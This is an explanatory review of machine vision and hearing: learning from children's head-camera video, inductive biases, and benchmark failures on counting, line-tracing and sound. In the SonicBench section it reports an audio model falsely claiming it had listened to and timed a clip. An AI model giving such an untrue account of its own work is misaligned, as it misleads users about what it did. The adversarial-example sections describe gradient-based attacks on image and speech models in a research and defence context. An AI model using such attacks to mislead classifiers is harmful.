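For vision, the amounts of data that models and children receive are closer than they look. People move their eyes about three times a second, so a child who is awake for ten hours gets about 108,000 glimpses a day. At that rate, a child would take 12 days to get as many glimpses as ImageNet has pictures, ten years to match CLIP's 400 million and 43 years to match DINOv3's 1.7 billion. But web photographs tend to show new scenes, while most of a child's glimpses show the same few rooms.

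Researchers can now train networks on video of what children see, recorded by small cameras that some families have put on their children's heads. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) showed that a generic network could learn useful visual categories from such video. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child, with transcripts of what people said. The network chose the right picture out of four in about 62 per cent of test trials, where chance is 25 per cent. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended this work to three children. But generic methods do much worse on head-camera video than on ImageNet, perhaps because the video is blurry, objects hide one another and the scenes repeat.

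Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, narrowed this gap by changing the training task. Their network, also a vision transformer, gets one full video frame and 10 per cent of the patches from a frame a fraction of a second later, and must predict the rest of the later frame. The full frame shows what things look like, so the few extra patches mostly add information about how things have moved.

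The researchers then get answers from the network by altering its input. To find the outline of a cup, they shift one patch of the cup and check which other pixels the network moves with it. After training on 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking life, the network identified the farther of two points more than 90 per cent of the time. It outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on large sets of hand-drawn outlines. A version trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the video just once, in order of the child's age.

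When Aw and colleagues instead hid 45 per cent of both frames, which leaves the same total amount of picture visible, performance fell sharply. So the network's efficiency depended on its designers' choice of what to hide. Its abilities are also limited to motion, depth, outlines and simple physics, and it cannot name anything it sees.

The order in which a network sees its training pictures can matter, as well as their content. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on photographs that started out blurry, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and improved on the schedule of human eyesight from birth to age 25. They tested the networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. Adults go by shape in about 96 per cent of decisions. An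 ordinary network trained on 1.5 million photographs did so in 34 per cent, and networks trained on the child-like schedule did so in 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the settings. At the 70 per cent setting, the network also classified ordinary photographs slightly better than the ordinary network did.

Shuffling the order of the stages weakened the effect, so the variety of altered pictures doesn't fully explain it. Low contrast mattered most, bringing shape decisions to 73 per cent by itself, compared with 41 per cent for blur. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) found that a similar schedule made self-supervised networks more robust to damaged pictures.

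### Where the assumptions went

Scale replaced one assumption, that neighbouring patches are related. Transformers trained on 303 million labelled photographs learned this from the data and outperformed networks that had it built in. Whisper's first version similarly worked without data augmentation because its training recordings already varied so much.

Other assumptions moved out of the network and into its training. Training a network to give the same output for random crops of a photograph teaches it that position and size do not change what the picture shows, which is close to the knowledge that convolution and pooling express. That assumption can be wrong for the task. DINOv3's objective rewarded agreement between crops so strongly that the model lost information about what was where in the image, and the objective needed an extra term to preserve it.

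People also build in knowledge when they choose the data. Siméoni and colleagues started with 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts. They grouped them by similarity, sampled evenly across the groups, and added pictures that resembled those in standard research collections, along with ImageNet itself. In a shorter training run, they compared this mixture with a raw sample:

| Test | Raw pictures | Selected mixture |
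|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| iNaturalist, species of plants and animals | 70.1% | 87.0% |
| Finding other photographs of a Paris landmark | 63.3 | 85.9 |

Choosing different training pictures raised the score on the species test by 17 points, with the same network, objective and length of training. Some of this gain comes from picking pictures that resemble the tests, so it reflects knowledge of the tasks as well as better coverage of the visual world.

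Text labels also introduce a bias, because captions name things but seldom give their distance. Siméoni and colleagues found that the typical error in estimating distances inside rooms was 0.31 metres with DINOv3's features and 0.49 to 0.59 metres with features from two leading caption-trained models. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in general-purpose chat models from 2024 and 2025. These models were notably better at naming objects than at geometry, and well behind specialist systems at both. Those that reasoned at length before answering did better on geometry.

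Aw and colleagues conclude that scale is enough when data are abundant, and that built-in structure helps when data are limited. They add that evolution or an automatic search could find this structure without a designer. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Colin Conwell and colleagues matched the training of convolutional networks and vision transformers and compared how well they predicted activity in people's visual cortex. The two designs did about equally well, and the training task and the choice of pictures mattered more than the architecture.

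## Where trained systems still fail, 2013 to 2026

Two functions can agree on every picture in a test set and still differ almost everywhere else. Researchers usually score networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, which are 50,000 points in a space with 150,528 dimensions, and a network can score well on them whatever its outputs at other points. To test whether trained networks compute the same function as people, researchers have used deliberately altered photographs and questions that people answer easily but that are rare in training.

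### Changes too small to see

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took a trained network and a photograph that it classified correctly. They held the weights fixed and adjusted the pixels, looking for the change r that minimises

c‖r‖ + error(x + r, l).

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes a search for small changes to a photograph that make a network give a chosen wrong label. The search minimizes an error term, which measures how far the network is from giving that label, plus a penalty on the size of the change, weighted by a constant. For nearly every photograph, the search found a change too faint for a person to notice. After such changes, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest labelled a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

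The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size in fooling a network. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues fooled a small network every time with changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still got about half of them right. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different pictures, so the cause could not be an accident in one network's weights.

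Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation in 2014 that needs only a weighted sum. A computer stores each input number in 256 steps, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the range. Take 150,528 inputs with weights of average size 0.01. Raise every input with a positive weight by one step, lower every input with a negative weight by one step, and the sum rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

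If the sum started at −2, it is now 3.9, which raises the probability from a standard output unit from 12 to 98 per cent. When the same changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.015.

A network of rectifiers is exactly linear within each of its regions, so the same attack works on it. The attacker computes the slope of the network's error with respect to each pixel, then changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε = 0.007, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's label for a photograph from "panda", with 58 per cent confidence, to "gibbon", with 99 per cent confidence.

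Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected in 2016 that a large number of inputs doesn't make a weighted sum fragile, because the sum itself also grows. For example, the classifier that decides whether a photograph is bright or dark has every weight equal to 0.01, so its sum runs from 0 for a black picture to 1,505 for a white one, and a shift of 5.9 hardly ever changes the answer. The attack succeeds only if the classes lie close together along the direction of the weights. The linear account therefore explains how small changes add up, but not why trained networks rely on directions in which cats and dogs are only a few units apart.

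Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed images of digits with a much larger ε of 0.25. An ordinary network misclassified 89 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 98 per cent in its mistakes. A shallow network of Gaussian units misclassified 55 per cent, but its average confidence in its mistakes was about 1 per cent. A Gaussian unit's response fades with distance from its stored centre, the same property that makes local learners need so many examples. Units that extrapolate a trend far beyond the training examples help a network generalise, but they also let an attacker change its output by a large amount.

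### Real cues that people don't use

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the small changes are not meaningless to begin with. They call a feature useful if it goes with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst small change to the picture. Networks trained only for accuracy have no reason to prefer robust features. To test whether the fragile ones carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues did the following with CIFAR-10:

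1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose another category at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly so that a trained network answers "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new training set looks randomly labelled to a person, but the second network, trained on it, classified 63 per cent of the ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing gives 10 per cent. The alterations were therefore not only quirks of the first network, because then the second would have learned nothing useful.

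Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year with adversarial examples built not to fool other networks. A new network trained on them learned nothing about ordinary photographs, so some adversarial examples are plain errors. People also respond to the fragile cues to some extent. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues flashed altered pictures at people for less than a tenth of a second and found that the alterations swayed their answers.

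On Ilyas's account, the labels don't determine which cues a learner should use, and the network's prior leads it to different cues from ours. Lu and colleagues measured another such difference, the network's preference for texture over shape. The network's sensitivity to small changes is nearly the reverse of the problem that worried Bengio and LeCun, in which the learner is too smooth for a target that varies a great deal. Around a photograph, people's answer stays the same, but the network's answer changes after a step of length 1.5, in a space where an all-black and an all-white picture are 388 apart.

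### How far defences have come

The most reliable defence is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put in its standard form in 2017:

minimise over the weights: the average of [the largest error for any change of at most ε per input].

At each training step, the program alters pictures to fool its own network, then trains the network on the altered pictures. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the resulting network classified 87 per cent of clean photographs correctly and 46 per cent of attacked ones. A network trained without this defence classifies almost none of the attacked photographs correctly.

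Robustness also seems to need more examples. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple case in which two classes form two round clouds of points. One example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy, but a classifier that stays accurate under small changes to every input needs a number of examples proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained larger networks on more data, including many artificial pictures, and reached 74 per cent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs and 94 per cent on clean ones. By 2025 the best entry on RobustBench, a public ranking, had reached about 75 per cent on attacked photographs. Undefended networks had long passed 99 per cent on clean ones.

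Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated their results and expected accuracy to level off at around 90 per cent. They also showed people some of the attacked pictures and estimated a similar limit for human accuracy, because some attacks at this strength change what a 32-by-32-pixel picture shows. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from a fault in the test.

Speech recognisers have the same weakness. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made a recogniser transcribe recordings as any sentence they chose, by altering each waveform while keeping it more than 99.9 per cent similar to the original.

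### Puzzles for children

Adversarial examples don't occur by accident, so a system could fail on them and still perform well on ordinary images. Tests of general chat models that accept images are more relevant to everyday vision. In a typical model, a vision transformer encodes the image once as a sequence of vectors, and a language model then attends to those vectors as it produces an answer.

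*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) contains 388 visual questions of 22 kinds, drawn from the sort of material given to children under 12. The tasks include finding the odd one out, following a line through a tangle and counting stacked blocks, and they need little language or knowledge. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 per cent, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent. Other leading models of the time scored between 14 and 34 per cent.

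Scores varied widely by task. On one line-following task, Gemini scored 83 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 56 per cent and three of the other four commercial models scored zero. No model scored above 20.5 per cent on stacked blocks, probably because the answer includes blocks hidden behind others. On a short version with 20 questions, most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored between the three-year-olds and the six-year-olds. Twenty questions is a small sample for matching a model to an age group.

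In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with 500 multiple-choice questions. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3, while GPT-5 averaged 67.3 and scored lowest, at 48, on following paths and shapes. Models often answered that a cat pictured with five legs had four, which suggests they relied on what cats usually have. Larger models in three open families were hardly better than smaller ones. Wang and colleagues connect these results to Moravec's paradox.

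### Tasks that need a second look

People solve many visual problems by moving their eyes, forming a guess and going back to check it. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built 17 tasks for which a single description of the picture is unlikely to be enough, such as counting regions, loops or matching shapes, reading the labels along a rope, or finding the differences between two panels. The correct answers were known because a program drew each problem, with random positions and shapes. An image generator then redrew it as a realistic scene, for example turning a maze into garden hedges. Redrawing could have made some of the answers wrong, but three people got 96.1 per cent of the 85 problems right, so few can have been affected.

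The best model working without tools, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 solved nothing on 11 of the 17 tasks. Increasing its reasoning effort from none to the maximum raised its score from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent and multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold. It also scored 2.4 per cent when it received the questions without the pictures.

The models undercounted in counting tasks, and the shortfall grew with the number of things to count. When they had to list the points along a path, most went wrong within the first one or two steps, and no model got a whole path right in 18 complete runs of the test. Many answered "none" nearly every time they were asked what differed between two panels.

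Zhang and colleagues then let three coding agents write and run their own image-processing programs:

| Problems solved | GPT-5.5, no tools | Codex (GPT-5.5) | Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | Claude Code (Fable 5) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a path (25) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
| All tasks (85) | 9 | 32 | 21 | 43 | 82 |

The agents gained most where a program could cut out a shape and measure it. The path tasks mostly resisted, for reasons that the builders of the blocks-world programs would have recognised. One agent had to count the closed regions in a network of beads and strands lying on cobblestones. For a connected network, the number of closed regions is

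strands − beads + 1.

The true count was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The agent's program separated objects from background by colour, missed some of the beads and strands among the cracks between the stones, and returned 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. In the hedge maze, another program mistook a shadowed stretch of hedge for a path. Each agent drew its program's output over the picture, where a person would have spotted the mistake at a glance, but submitted the answer anyway. Agents took 12 to 15 minutes per problem, compared with about half a minute for a person.

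### Scores on a filtered test

The largest of these tests is also the most recent. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, published 2,876 short-answer questions in November 2026. A question qualified only if three adults, working separately and with at most 60 seconds each, all gave the correct answer from the picture alone. Here are some of the scores of two OpenAI models, counting a question as solved if any of three tries was right:

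| Kind of question (number) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grids (81) | 54.3% | 92.6% |
| Tracing lines (25) | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Mirror images (64) | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Single characters (484) | 19.6% | 53.9% |
| Exact wording of a text (137) | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting (131) | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All (2,876) | 37.2% | 65.6% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of the eight models, and no model did better than its 27.5 per cent on counting.

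These scores do not measure how accurately models see in everyday use, because Su and colleagues, after checking the questions with people, removed those that models already answered reliably. If a model can answer 96 of 100 easy questions and the filter removes 90 that every model gets right, that model scores 6 out of 10 on the rest. Su and colleagues do not state which models they used for the filter or where they set the threshold. A model used for the filter will look worse than one that was not, so some of the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could come from the filter.

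Allowing models three tries has the opposite effect. If a model solves 65.6 per cent of questions in at least one of three tries, its average success rate on a single try is between 21.9 and 65.6 per cent. For counting, the range is 9.2 to 27.5 per cent. All three people had to answer correctly on their first try.

Some of the mistakes that Su and colleagues report are easy to understand. A speech bubble in a comic contained the misspelt word "cirto", and four leading models all read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout". Knowledge of language usually helps readers and speech recognisers, but here it overrode what was on the page. Another picture showed 106 rings of one colour. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries, and described counting by coordinates. Counting 106 rings in 60 seconds is hard for a person too, so that question fits the rule about easy questions poorly.

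### Seeing what a scene implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests inference from pictures and short videos, such as whether a van would fit between two parked cars or why somebody stopped running after a bus. It excludes any question that a close-up of the right spot would settle. On the remaining 522 questions, people scored 93.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 per cent. Without the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6 per cent.

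The researchers had tried to exclude questions of pure perception, but perception still caused most of the failures. They sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause and attributed 53 per cent to errors about something visible, 41 per cent to errors about something the viewer has to infer, and only 5 per cent to faulty reasoning from correct facts. The second group includes cases in which the model missed a decisive visual cue, which made up 21 per cent of all failures. If those cases count as perception errors, perception's share rises to 74 per cent.

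The most common error depended on the type of question. When models had to predict what would happen next, they most often misjudged which way a person or object was facing. On questions about whether something would fit, 62 per cent of their errors were about size.

The models did better when they could crop, zoom and write code. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent inside Claude Code. Across the four pairings of model and tools, total failures fell from 944 to 759. But the models mistook overlap in the picture for contact or alignment in space almost as often as before, 101 times compared with 102. Zooming in adds no information about distance, because a pixel's position still gives only a line of sight.

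### Hearing the sound and not only the words

Machines may not hear better than they see, even though speech recognisers now transcribe sentences read aloud in café noise more accurately than human listeners do. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 general audio models, which answer spoken or written questions about a recording, on 2,400 questions about 12 physical properties of sound. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50 per cent. Some questions ask about one clip, for instance whether its pitch is high or low, and others compare two clips, for instance by asking which is louder. The differences are much larger than the smallest ones people can hear.

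| Correct answers | Three listeners | Qwen3-Omni (best model) | GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Pitch | 93% | 87% | 71% |
| Number of sounds | 100% | 82% | 67% |
| Loudness | 87% | 75% | 52% |
| Direction | 83% | 51% | 50% |
| Distance | 80% | 51% | 55% |
| All 12 properties | 91% | 72% | 59% |

About half of the systems scored close to chance overall. No system could tell the direction of a sound, though several could judge pitch fairly well. People found it easier to compare two sounds than to judge one, scoring 100 per cent on pitch comparisons and 87 per cent on single sounds. In contrast, Qwen3-Omni scored 83 per cent on pitch comparisons and 90 per cent on single clips. One system that could reason at length got a question about duration wrong after writing that it had listened to the sound and timed it at about 2.5 seconds.

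*PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined pitch more closely, testing five newer models on 28 tasks. The best model, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus, averaged 53.9 per cent. Two specialised programs, one of which used a formula from 2002, averaged 73.2 and 75.2 per cent. Qwen named single notes correctly 92 per cent of the time, a task few people can do without a reference note, while Gemini 3.1 Pro managed 15 per cent on the same recordings. But Qwen identified the higher of two notes only 73 per cent of the time, and it named all the notes of a chord correctly 12 per cent of the time. At following one voice through a Bach chorale, Qwen scored 46 and the specialised programs scored 27 and 15.

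Some models already outperform people on some abilities that involve sound. *RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 audio models with 24 people on tests arranged according to a psychological theory of human abilities. People came seventh overall. They were behind 17 models on reasoning about recordings and 12 on memory, but ahead of all of them on auditory processing, which covers tasks such as telling overlapping speech sounds apart and tracking a rhythm. The models were again weakest at locating sounds, with a median score of 28 per cent and a best of 46. Two Gemini models reproduced spoken sequences perfectly, but no model passed 60 per cent at remembering patterns of non-speech sounds.

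### Several people talking

Transcription itself still breaks down when people talk at once. The microphone receives the sum of the voices,

x(t) = s₁(t) + s₂(t),

so each measurement has two unknowns, as with paint and light in a photograph. Listeners separate the voices by direction, by pitch and by what each speaker is likely to say next. In 2018 the organisers of the CHiME-5 competition recorded dinner parties in real homes, with four friends at each and the microphones set around the rooms. Their own reference system had a word error rate of about 73 per cent, and the best entry still had 46. In a later far-microphone test with several people talking, error rates ran from 38.7 to 94.9 per cent.

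If one voice can vary in m independent ways, two voices together can vary in 2m. A learner that stored whole recordings would need an example for every pair of variations, just as template matching needs a template for every pair of motifs in a picture. A system can avoid this only by finding something in the sound that belongs to one speaker and following it.

Other transcription failures have simpler causes. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recognisers on streamed English dictation. Two commercial systems, from Zoom and OpenAI, had almost the same word error rate on normal speech in a quiet room, 7.4 and 7.3 per cent. On whispered speech, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7 per cent, mostly because it left words out, while OpenAI's rose to 8.8. A Whisper-based system that the researchers ran themselves, and so could inspect, had an error rate of 10.1 per cent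 on whispered speech. The rate was 51.4 per cent when they added a separate program to remove silence, because that program treated whispering as silence and discarded it before it reached the recogniser. The whispered set was 16 messages from one person, but the systems that had dropped whispered words did so again in a collection of 107 speakers.

### Detail that never arrives

Some of the failures in vision may also happen because information is lost before the answering stage, as the whispers were. If two pictures x and x′ produce the same representation, Φ(x) = Φ(x′), no later stage can give them different answers.

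Wang and colleagues suggest that cutting a picture into patches breaks up continuous lines, but the cutting can't be the whole reason for the failure. A standard vision transformer represents each patch with at least as many numbers as the patch has pixel values, so the exact position where a line leaves one patch and enters the next can survive. Detail is more likely to be lost when a program shrinks a large photograph, or in later layers whose training didn't reward keeping it, as happened with DINOv3's patches.

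Chen and colleagues argue instead that models fail because they convert shapes into verbal descriptions that can't capture them. If that were the main obstacle, systems that answer by drawing should do better. The researchers adapted 280 of their questions for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best generator answered 18.3 per cent correctly and solved none of the mazes. This is only weak evidence against their explanation, because the scoring was different and the generators may have had other weaknesses.

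An encoder that handles variation by ignoring whatever doesn't change an object's name often loses details such as the direction of a fox's gaze or the number of rings in an image. A simple function might be enough to answer a question about these details, but not if the encoder has removed its input.

### Detail that arrives unused

To find out where audio systems lose information about sound, Sun and colleagues took the audio encoders out of eight systems and froze them. They then trained a very small classifier, called a probe, to read each property of the sound from an encoder's output. The probes were at least 60 per cent accurate overall for every encoder, while most of the complete systems stayed near 50 per cent. Sun and colleagues concluded that the encoders capture pitch, loudness and the other properties, but that the later stages fail to use them.

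Sixty per cent is only modestly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each probe also trained on about 50 examples of the same question it was tested on, while the complete system had only the question's wording. But some probes reached nearly 90 per cent accuracy for certain properties, which is hard to explain unless the encoder's output contains the information. Two of the eight systems, both from the Qwen family, matched or beat their own probes. The later stages can therefore learn to use the encoder's output, and seem to have done so in those two systems.

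When a small probe can learn a property from 50 examples, the property can't be a highly varying function of the representation. The encoder has already done the hard part, and the system mainly lacks training on the question. This fits the results of Liessens Dujardin and colleagues, in which two models of the same generation scored 92 and 15 per cent at naming a note.

### Looking once

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures on their test to the lack of repeated looking. Of all these tests, their path tasks come closest to the functions that local learners struggled to learn. For example, two ropes might run side by side down a picture and meet in 20 places, where they either cross or touch and turn back. The rope that starts on the left ends on the left if the number of crossings is even and on the right if it is odd. The answer is the parity of 20 small details, so changing any one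 of them reverses it. Connectedness, which perceptrons with small detectors could not compute, depends on distant details in a similar way.

A person can solve this in 20 easy steps by tracing the rope with a finger. Ordinary training on end points alone would run into the same trouble as training on parity, but a model that reasons in words can produce its own intermediate results by writing down where the rope is after each meeting.

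The models that Zhang and colleagues tested had that option but didn't benefit much from it, because they lost the path in the first step or two. A model that got each step right 95 per cent of the time would follow 20 steps correctly in 36 per cent of attempts and would rarely fail on the first. Failing so early points to trouble reading a single crossing from the picture, which comes before working out parity.

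Once a system has found each object separately, counting them is a simple sum that even a perceptron can compute. An exact count is still hard to get. A system that registers each of 106 rings correctly 99 per cent of the time would get all of them right only about a third of the time. But its total would usually be off by no more than one or two, whereas GPT-6 Astra's first answer was off by 50. Errors that large come from missing whole parts of the scene or merging neighbouring objects, and a more careful search would reduce them, whether by attention, zooming or a program.

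Models have improved faster at following lines than at counting. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 84 per cent of Su and colleagues' 25 line-tracing questions, against 28 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With three tries per question, random guessing among four possible end points would succeed 58 per cent of the time, well below Astra's score.
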